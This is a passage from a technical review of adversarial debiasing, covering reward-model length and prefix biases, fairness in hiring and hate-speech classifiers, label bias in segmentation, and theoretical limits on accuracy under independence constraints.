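| Without R | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 58.6% |
| Without K(s) | 67.3% | 81.1% | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| Without K(u) | 64.0% | 81.6% | 63.9% | 59.0% |
| Without K(s) and K(u) | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

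On maths, CausalRM gained 2.2 points in-distribution and 2.6 out-of-distribution over the standard model, but the gains were uneven. In-distribution, accuracy rose by 6.2 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.8 on the other. Two of the five out-of-distribution benchmarks account for nearly all of the improvement on that set. The problems in these five differ from the training data, but length may still be linked to correctness in the same way, so they test debiasing only loosely.

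Language models trained on CausalRM's scores also improved. Their final answers were correct 74.0% of the time in-distribution and 89.6% out-of-distribution, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for models trained with the standard reward model. The best competing method reached 72.5% and 88.5%.

For the prefix test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset's training data. If they chose these responses at random, only one response has the phrase in 68% of the training pairs, and it is the preferred one in 94% of those. In the test data, 30% of both preferred and rejected responses had the phrase. A standard model that always favoured the phrase when only one response had it would therefore be right about 62% of the time. The standard model's actual accuracy was 59.2%, down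 from 70.6% with clean data, while CausalRM's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. This test is the strongest evidence for CausalRM because the cue is known, strong and irrelevant.

Yang and colleagues measured sensitivity to length by grouping the preferred maths responses by length and taking the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.13 for the version without the adversary, and 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods that receive length as a known cue. The baselines mostly penalised long responses, as did the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested.

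### Where a predictive cue can go

If length predicts preference in the training data, the loss treats it as relevant to the reward. An adversary could use length in u to predict preference, so the reversed gradient pushes it out of u. The reconstruction term still favours keeping length somewhere. K(s) and K(u) have the same weight, so the penalty for storing length is the same in either part, but storing it in s also lowers the preference loss. The objective therefore favours putting predictive cues such as length in s, which determines the reward, even though the method is meant to keep length out of it.

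The adversary does not force length into s, because the encoder can mix a second feature into u with the opposite sign, as in the example with two cues. If u contains length minus a suitable multiple of quality, u no longer helps a linear adversary, but the linear layer can still reconstruct length from s and u together. However, the preference loss still pulls length into s whenever length improves the predictions.

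Only the bottleneck K(s) opposes this pull, and it is weak. It measures information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and 2 nats are ample to record whether a response is long or short. A pair of responses therefore needs 4 nats, which add a penalty of 0.004 at 0.001 per nat. In the example where people prefer the long response 55% of the time, knowing which one is longer lowers the preference loss from 0.693 to 0.688. This reduction of 0.005 exceeds the penalty, so even this faint cue is worth encoding in s. For the planted prefix, the reduction should be many times the penalty.

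The bottleneck helps if length predicts preference only because better answers tend to be longer. Once s encodes quality, also encoding length increases the bottleneck's penalty without improving the prediction, so the loss is lower without it. This requires the reward model to capture quality well enough to make length redundant. If the model is right on only 70% of pairs, other cues, including length, could still explain a lot.

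Yang and colleagues prove that if the scored part has certain properties, it contains exactly the true causes of the reward, up to an invertible transformation. One of these properties, which would exclude length, is that the part's distribution stays the same across several environments that differ only in spurious factors. But the objective never compares environments, so it doesn't enforce this property.

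A better loss function could not fully replace such information. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the true causes can be recovered if the spurious cue is measured or if annotators differ in the cues they follow. If length sways every annotator, it looks exactly like a true cause.

### What the ablations can show

The planted prefix should have ended up in s, yet CausalRM hardly used it. The adversary contributes to this, since removing it lowers the score on the in-distribution prefix test by 3.3 points. But CausalRM without the adversary is still 8.1 points ahead of the standard model, so the adversary doesn't account for most of the protection.

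It does not come from the bottleneck on s alone either. Removing K(s) lowers accuracy on that test by 0.5 points, while removing K(u) lowers it by 6.7, although the reward head never uses u. This is probably because K(u) stabilises the adversarial training. Without it, the encoder can raise the adversary's loss indefinitely by enlarging the values in u, and the resulting gradients disturb the layers that s and u share. With neither penalty, accuracy falls below chance, which suggests that training has broken down.

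On maths, removing the adversary lowers CausalRM's score by 3.1 points in-distribution and 4.1 out-of-distribution, which puts it below the standard model. The adversary could produce this benefit without removing spurious cues. When the encoder splits the embedding, some information about whether a solution is correct can end up in u, where the reward head cannot use it. The adversary pushes this information out of u, leaving s as the only useful place for it. Keeping this information in s makes the reward model more accurate, whether or not its length bias changes.

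In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM gave the altered solution a lower reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. So CausalRM responds more reliably to correctness, which could also explain its flat length curve. The curve covers only preferred responses, which in the maths data are correct solutions. A model that detects correctness better would give them similar scores even if it still had some length bias.

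The length measure is also weak because it averages over different prompts. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of the comparisons, so scores for different prompts are not on a common scale. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such averages can mislead. They applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from an average strength of 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newest models now favoured short responses, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

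The ablations are also hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the version with a single part instead of two has accuracy identical to InfoRM's on every benchmark. If it is the same model, its bottleneck had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.001, so the comparison changes both the number of parts and the bottleneck weight. Second, Yang and colleagues kept the other settings fixed when they removed a term. The full model's accuracy on the test benchmarks peaks around those settings, which puts every reduced version at a disadvantage.

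A more direct test would train separate probes on s and u for length and for the prefix. If the method works as intended, a probe should detect the prefix in u and not in s. As with MABR, there is also no control with random targets.

### The user's objective as the bias target

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use an adversary with a named target. They study a cue in the prompt that arises when people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. In a public Anthropic dataset, some annotators judged helpfulness and mostly asked for assistance, while others judged harmlessness and tried to provoke harmful answers. A reward model can learn to treat the type of prompt as a sign of what people want, and then fail to predict how someone who wants help would judge responses to a provocative prompt.

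Their model passes a fixed embedding from Llama-3-8B through a three-layer encoder. Two reward heads, one for each objective, take the encoder's output as input. The adversary uses the same output to predict the annotator's objective, with λ = 1. The objective is a proxy for the type of prompt, which the training data does not label. The encoder's output does not need to contain the objective, because the choice of head already supplies it.

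An earlier team had added synthetic labels for how each group would judge the other group's prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build training sets in which the prompt type matched the objective in 50% to 100% of examples. The table gives accuracy on new examples. The single-head model also takes the objective as an input.

| Matching examples in training | Mismatched test: one head | Mismatched test: two heads | Mismatched test: two heads, adversary | Matched test: two heads | Matched test: two heads, adversary |
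|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

The adversary helped most at 80% and 90%, where it added 2.7 and 2.6 points on mismatched examples without reducing accuracy on matched ones. The first row, at 50%, is a control, because the prompt type is unrelated to the objective and the adversary has no real pattern to learn. Accuracy still rose by 0.8 points there, so some of the gain in the other rows may be a general effect of the reversed gradient, while the rest depends on what the adversary predicts.

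At 100%, the adversary did not help. Each reward head had seen only one type of prompt, so no training example showed how its group would judge the other type. Removing the prompt type from the embedding cannot supply those judgements. In the row above, the 10% of exceptions were enough for a gain. The first update in the two-cue example likewise came entirely from the exceptions.

The target also overlaps with useful information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the right response depends on the prompt, since a summary, for example, should be more concise than a story. An encoder that removed every trace of the prompt type could not make such distinctions, although the matched accuracy in this experiment shows no such harm. The method also requires each annotator's objective, which was known here but which chatbot users rarely state.

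### Editing a finished reward model

Three methods from 2026 edit a trained reward model instead, but all need a list of possible cues. Fein and colleagues subtract one direction from the final embedding, such as the direction from concise to padded answers. This reduced the biases against length and hedging but did not work for flattery. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only the reward head and chooses new corrections for each dataset, with average gains of 7 to 18 points on three bias benchmarks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) fixes fewer than 2% of the neurons at their median values, with small and mixed effects on reward-model benchmarks.

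Correcting one named cue can make the language model exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each word fragment in the response. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 fragments, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Hedging lengthens a response, so the penalty favours leaving it out. The correction would still have passed a test that measured only the reward model's length bias.

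## What removal costs in accuracy

In many of the experiments so far, removing a cue with an adversary reduced accuracy somewhat. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* appears to show the opposite for networks trained to score job applicants. For eight of nine embedding models, the network with an adversary for gender had a lower error than the network without one.

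### Hiring scores and gender

The data are 24,000 synthetic CVs, half of them for women. Each has a short biography, structured features such as education and languages, and two suitability scores between 0 and 1, one unbiased and one biased by gender. The networks learned from the biased score because a real employer would have only biased records.

Nine pre-trained models turned the biographies into embeddings. Classifiers trained on these and the structured features predicted gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. When names, pronouns and titles were removed from the biographies, accuracy was still 74.5% to 80%.

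The study chose λ together with the other settings. It rated each network by its validation error plus a weight times the divergence between its predicted scores for men and for women. For each of several weights from 0 to 5, an automatic search tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the best network. The study then discarded any network that another beat on both error and divergence, leaving the Pareto front. It took the network with the lowest divergence among those on the front whose error was at most 30% (10% for scrubbed biographies) above that of the network chosen for error alone. Networks without an adversary went through the same selection.

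The table averages the results over the nine embedding models. Error is the average distance from the biased score. The 100 best candidates by the unbiased score are 49 men and 51 women. The last two columns show how many of them the networks also ranked in their top 100.

| Biographies and training | Error | Divergence | Men found (of 49) | Women found (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no adversary | 0.057 | 0.227 | 45.8 | 20.2 |
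| Original, adversary | 0.039 | 0.092 | 44.8 | 31.0 |
| Scrubbed, no adversary | 0.060 | 0.022 | 40.0 | 33.7 |
| Scrubbed, adversary | 0.049 | 0.024 | 43.0 | 35.2 |

On the original biographies, the adversary added eleven qualified women to the shortlist and removed one qualified man. Scrubbing the text reduced the divergence much more than the adversary did. On scrubbed text, the adversary lowered the divergence for four embedding models and raised it for five.

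The lower error is odd, because the biased score depends on gender and should be harder to predict without it. Uneven tuning is a likely explanation. Without an adversary, the network with GloVe word vectors had an error of 0.029, lower than any network with an adversary, while the networks with OpenAI's two embedding models had errors of 0.062 and 0.074. Richer embeddings should not do that much worse, so the search probably found poor settings for them. The selection rule also allowed some loss of accuracy in exchange for fairness, with or without an adversary. The study does not report the chosen values of λ, and it did not train a new probe for gender after debiasing. It therefore provides little evidence of how much accuracy is lost by removing gender. The gain in qualified women is better evidence, because it uses the unbiased score.

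### Cost against adversary strength

Varying λ with everything else fixed gives a more direct measure. Talukdar and colleagues did this with their hate-speech classifier, which also learns to mark the words annotators gave as reasons for their labels. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the words that influenced each prediction matched the annotators' words. The gap in the table is the largest difference in this measure between any two of the eight groups. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the three classes. The main text and the appendix give different results for the same settings.

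| λ | Gap | Macro-F1, main text | Macro-F1, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 (main text) or 0.061 (appendix) | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 73.9 | 73.4 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

The gap shrinks steadily as λ grows. At λ = 0.5, the adversary raises macro-F1 by 0.7 points according to the main text but lowers it by 2.0 according to the appendix, so its effect on performance is unclear. Talukdar and colleagues list a single random seed, and with 1,924 test posts the standard error of accuracy is about one point. Any loss is probably small, but these figures are not precise enough to distinguish a small loss from none.

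Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, looked at predictions that are accurate and still mislead. Researchers who study how roads affect forests often take forest cover from a model that reads satellite images, and then regress it on the distance to the nearest road. Write X for this distance and ν for the model's error, the predicted minus the true cover. The errors shift the estimated slope by

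Cov(ν, X) / Var(X)

Suppose the model overestimates forest cover by 5 percentage points far from roads and underestimates it by 5 points near them. Its average error is 0, but the regression overestimates forest loss near roads by 10 points.

Sanford and colleagues trained an adversary to predict the distance to the road from the model's errors. Computing those errors requires the true forest cover, so every training point needs a label for it as well as a distance. They used 20,621 points in West Africa that people had labelled from high-resolution images. An ordinary model exaggerated the link between roads and missing forest, while the adversarial model recovered the slope given by the true labels.

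They then raised λ from 0 to 1 for two kinds of forest model, a logistic regression and a deep network. The bias in the slope soon disappeared in both. The squared error of the predictions rose for the logistic regression, as they had expected, but fell for the deep network. They suggest that the adversary reduced overfitting in the deep network.

This adversary need not conflict with accuracy. A perfect model has an error of 0 everywhere, which says nothing about roads, even if forests really are sparser near them. Too large a λ still does harm. In the simplest version, a linear regression predicts the errors from the distance, and the adversary's loss is the mean squared error that remains. If the forest model's own loss is also its mean squared error, the objective T − λA becomes

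(1 − λ)·(mean squared error) + λ·(the part of it that distance explains)

At λ = 1 the model gains nothing from reducing errors unrelated to distance, and above 1 it gains from adding them. Sanford and colleagues note that predicting by coin flip would satisfy their constraint. They also found that single runs can fail, and that an ordinary model or the hand-labelled points alone sometimes gave a better slope. A simpler remedy is to estimate the bias on the labelled points and subtract it from the slope. In their simulation this worked better than the adversary when labels were few, but the adversary gave more precise estimates on the real data.

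### A lower bound on the errors

An adversary trained on the embedding instead of the model's errors can penalise a model that makes no errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019) derived a lower bound on the resulting error in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a classifier's predictions are independent of the group, the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive.

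The proof is short. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates and e₀ and e₁ the error rates. Independence means that the classifier predicts "positive" for the same share r of both groups. Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels only through examples that the classifier gets wrong. So |p₀ − r| is at most e₀, and |r − p₁| is at most e₁. Therefore

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≤ e₀ + e₁

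The proof holds for any network and training method. It also covers embeddings, because predictions made from an embedding that is independent of the group are also independent of the group.

In the example with two cues, the bias cue defines two equally large groups. The label is +1 for 90% of the examples with bias cue +1 and for 10% of those with bias cue −1. If the embedding keeps no information about the bias cue, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 80%. Accuracy is then at most 60%, even though the core cue predicts the label perfectly.

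The classifier needs the bias cue to reach even 60% accuracy. If it predicts +1 for 50 of 100 examples in each group, it makes at least 40 errors per group. In the first group, 90 labels are +1, so the best it can do is choose 50 of these and miss the other 40. In the second, only 10 labels are +1, so the best it can do is choose those 10 and mislabel 40 others. It has to know the group to make these choices. If it used only the core cue, it would predict +1 more often in one group than in the other. Ignoring both cues would make the rates equal but reduce accuracy to 50%.

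The cap on accuracy disappears on test data without the correlation. Both base rates are then 50%, so the bound is 0, and a classifier that uses only the core cue is always right and makes predictions that are independent of the bias cue. The same classifier violates the independence requirement on the training data, where the two cues are correlated.

Training that fully enforced the requirement would not find this solution. The classifier with 60% accuracy gets all the exceptions right, but only five ninths of the examples where the cues agree. It would be 78% accurate on test data with equal numbers of both. It uses the bias cue in the opposite direction, as the visual question-answering network did when the reversal was too strong.

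In fairness applications, the cap on accuracy often remains, because the base rates may also differ among the people the model will judge. The bound does not depend on group sizes, so overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy for a small group is low. If the first group made up 95% of the population, a classifier could be right about everyone in that group and wrong about 80% of the others, and still be 96% accurate overall.

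Partial removal reduces accuracy less. If the shares of positive predictions in the two groups differ by d, the same steps show that the error rates add up to at least |p₀ − p₁| − d. Small values of λ leave much of the dependence in place, which helps to explain why they often reduce accuracy only slightly.

### Adversaries that see the task label

Equality of odds is a weaker requirement that avoids the cap on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues showed their adversary the true label in order to enforce it. With two classes, it requires the groups to have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates (*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, 2019). A perfect classifier always meets this requirement because it gives the same answer for every member of a class, so 100% accuracy is possible in the two-cue example.

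In the two-cue example, suppose an adversary that reads both the embedding and the task label has already learned that the cues agree 90% of the time. From the label alone, it gives the correct bias cue a probability of 0.9 when the cues agree and 0.1 when they do not. The first update is then proportional to

core weight: 0.5

bias weight: 0.4 − 0.18λ

When the adversary is also given the label, the bias weight stays at 0 at λ = 2.2 and the core weight takes its full step. With the ordinary adversary, holding the bias weight at 0 cut the core weight's step to 0.18. The steps differ because the core cue gives the first adversary no information beyond what the label already provides.

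Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* that, for linear relationships, the best classifier's output can be correlated with the bias variable B overall but not among examples with the same label. In their model, a signal S determines the label and, in the training data only, also influences B. The best classifier recovers S and computes the label from it, so its output is correlated with B. Among examples with the same label, the output does not vary, so it cannot be correlated with B.

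They replaced the adversary with penalties that measure dependence directly, one of them the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. In an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, they varied the share of dogs with dark fur and kept the share of cats with light fur equal to it. The table gives accuracy on test data in which fur colour and species are unrelated.

| Dark dogs in training | No debiasing | Independence overall | Independence within each class |
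|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |

Requiring overall independence lowered accuracy by up to 4 points, with the largest drops where the correlation was strong but incomplete. Requiring independence within each class mainly helped by avoiding this loss, and it never raised accuracy by more than 2 points over training without debiasing.

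Reimers and colleagues report larger gains on small synthetic images, where every cross was green and every square violet. Their three penalties reached 84% to 85% accuracy, against 82% without debiasing and 74% to 77% for four earlier methods. This comparison is less convincing because they tuned their own methods on unbiased validation data but took the settings of the earlier methods from the original papers. The penalties would also have nothing to measure if each class had exactly one colour, since colour would then be constant within a class.

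Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, tested label-conditioned adversaries in an adversarially trained network. Their adversary passes the embedding through a layer shared by all classes and a layer specific to the example's class, then adds the two outputs. They used the tweets with race labels, skewed as in their earlier work on diverse adversaries, and biographies with four groups defined by gender and wealth. The base rates in the skewed tweets are 80% and 20%, so full independence would cap accuracy at 70% on data with that skew.

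Each method is represented by its fairest model among those that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on development data. The gap is the difference in true-positive rates, in points. For the biographies, it is the sum of four groups' differences from the average, so it is larger than in earlier experiments.

| Training | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
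| No adversary | 72.3% | 38.8 | 81.5% | 44.5 |
| Ordinary adversary | 68.1% | 7.1 | 77.2% | 38.0 |
| Larger ordinary adversary | 72.5% | 8.0 | 77.9% | 37.9 |
| Label as an extra input | 67.9% | 6.3 | 77.6% | 40.1 |
| One adversary per class | 68.3% | 4.7 | 77.6% | 34.5 |
| Shared and class-specific layers | 70.3% | 4.8 | 77.6% | 36.3 |

The two designs with separate parts for each class have the smallest gaps on both datasets. Just adding the label to the input did little to narrow them, perhaps because the adversary then cannot easily process the embedding differently for each class. The effect on accuracy is less clear. A larger adversary without the label was the most accurate of the adversarial versions on both datasets, so capacity may matter more than the label here. On the tweets, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 10 points with the ordinary adversary and 0.5 with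 shared and class-specific layers. Han and colleagues' design has slightly larger gaps in this comparison than one adversary per class, although they say it is clearly better.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that requiring an embedding to be independent of the group, both overall and within each class, destroys the embedding when base rates differ between groups. With two classes, independence within each class means that each group's embeddings are a mixture of the same two distributions, one per class, in proportions set by the group's base rate. Overall independence requires this mixture to be the same for every group. When the proportions differ, that is possible only if the two distributions are identical, and then the embedding contains no information about the label.

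### Correlations that are almost complete

Conditioning the adversary on the class label helps only if some examples break the correlation between class and bias. If every dog is bright and every cat dark, brightness is constant within each class, and a label-conditioned adversary has nothing to learn. The first row of the table for cats and dogs shows this, as none of the methods improved on ordinary training.

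Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *SABAF*, describe how the conflict grows with the correlation. For an embedding z, a label y and a bias target b, they prove that

I(z; y) ≤ I(z; b) + H(y|b)

The embedding z contains no more information about the label y than about y and the bias target b together. That joint information is I(z; b) plus whatever z adds about y once b is known, which is at most H(y|b). In the two-cue example, H(y|b) is 0.47 bits, so an embedding with no information about the bias cue can hold less than half of the label's 1 bit. If the cues agreed 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.08 bits.

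Li and colleagues tested removal methods on handwritten digits, giving each digit its own colour in training and random colours in the test. In earlier studies, each digit's colour had varied enough to overlap somewhat with those of other digits. With less variation, every existing method's advantage over ordinary training shrank sharply, until the two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. The bound only partly explains these scores. It limits what an embedding can hold on data with the training correlation, which is why the two goals conflict during training, but the limit does not apply to a test with random colours. The network also has little from which to learn a digit's shape, because the training data contain so few exceptions to the correlation.

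Their own method filters the attribute out of the image before classification and does not use the task label. It tolerated stronger correlations, but it also stopped helping when the correlation was strong enough, unless it had access to data from a wider distribution than the biased training data.

### Wrong and overlapping pseudo-labels

The bound depends on the bias target, so it also applies to pseudo-labels, which can be wrong in two different ways.

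Random errors in a pseudo-label weaken the gradient but don't change the effect of complete removal. Suppose the pseudo-label copies the bias cue but is wrong for a random 20% of examples. The examples it marks +1 are then 80% true +1 and 20% true −1, and those it marks −1 are the reverse. The two marked groups have the same distribution of embeddings only if the two true groups do, so removing the pseudo-label completely would still remove the cue, with the same loss of accuracy. Because the gradient is weaker, λ has to be larger. In the first step of the two-cue example, the bias weight stays at 0 when λ is 1.33 instead of 0.8, and the core weight's step is again 0.18.

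Systematic pseudo-label errors that follow the task label are worse. If the pseudo-label agrees with the task label in 98% of examples, its base rates in the two classes are 98% and 2%, and accuracy is capped at 52%. If the two labels are identical, accuracy falls to chance. Testing on data without the original correlation does not help if the pseudo-label captures the features that determine the task label. This is consistent with the collapse in native-language identification, where the pseudo-label resembled the prediction of a simple native-language classifier. Giving the adversary the task label limits the loss, because the encoder then has to remove only the variation within each class.

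An engineer can check for overlap before training by counting how often each task label occurs with each value of the pseudo-label. For two groups of equal size, the cap on accuracy is 100% minus half the difference in their base rates. This calculation does not apply when the adversary receives only part of the task head's input, as in natural language inference.

### Biased task labels

These losses of accuracy are measured on the assumption that the task labels are correct. Suppose half of each group should have a positive label, but annotators gave one to 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. If predictions are independent of group, the two groups' error rates against the annotations add up to at least 20%, yet the predictions can match the true labels perfectly. Part of the apparent loss therefore comes from correcting the annotators' bias. A label-conditioned adversary is a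 poor choice here because a model can meet its requirement by exactly reproducing the biased annotations.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested gradient reversal under such conditions. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. In photographs of faces, they shrank the outlines for half of the women and left the men's unchanged. In microscope images of cells and photographs of skin lesions, they gave one group looser outlines drawn by other annotators. The table gives the overlap with the reference outlines, then the difference between the groups, in points.

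| Training | Faces | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 93.1%, 5.5 | 91.2%, 4.4 | 81.7%, 19.6 |
| Gradient reversal | 92.4%, 6.7 | 91.8%, 3.7 | 80.3%, 13.9 |
| Group-conditioned network | 96.8%, 0.5 | 91.8%, 3.6 | 85.8%, 6.7 |

Gradient reversal widened the gap on faces and narrowed it on the other two datasets. The group-conditioned network uses group information instead of removing it. It learns a separate adjustment of the embedding for each group, which absorbs that group's annotation style, and at inference it applies the reference group's adjustment to every image. It did better than gradient reversal on faces and skin lesions, but it requires knowing which group has the cleaner outlines.

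Hiding the group from a network cannot correct wrong outlines in its training data. If the outlines are correct for men but too small for women, and the network cannot tell men from women, the best it can do is a compromise that is somewhat wrong for both. A compromise does less harm in hiring, because a network that cannot tell which applicants had their scores lowered predicts slightly low scores for everyone and can still rank them correctly. This may be why the adversary helped to find qualified women.

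Biased labels also distort fairness measurements. When Parikh and colleagues raised the share of shrunken outlines for women from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the biased labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 against clean labels. An engineer who used the biased labels to choose λ could therefore make the model less fair.

Equal base rates in the training data can make gradient reversal more useful even when the labels remain biased. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) used tweets labelled by crowd workers, who tend to mark harmless tweets in African-American English as abusive. At first, an adversary for dialect hardly changed the disparities. Iftimie and Zinn then dropped tweets in white-aligned English until both dialects had the same distribution of labels. With this training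 set, gradient reversal reduced the gap between dialects in the share of normal tweets the model recognised from 19.9 to 15.0 points. The rate at which the model wrongly called tweets abusive fell from 10.7% to 8.6% for African-American English and rose from 4.9% to 5.9% for white-aligned English. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.9%, but the same crowd workers labelled the test data, so some of the new errors may be correct answers.
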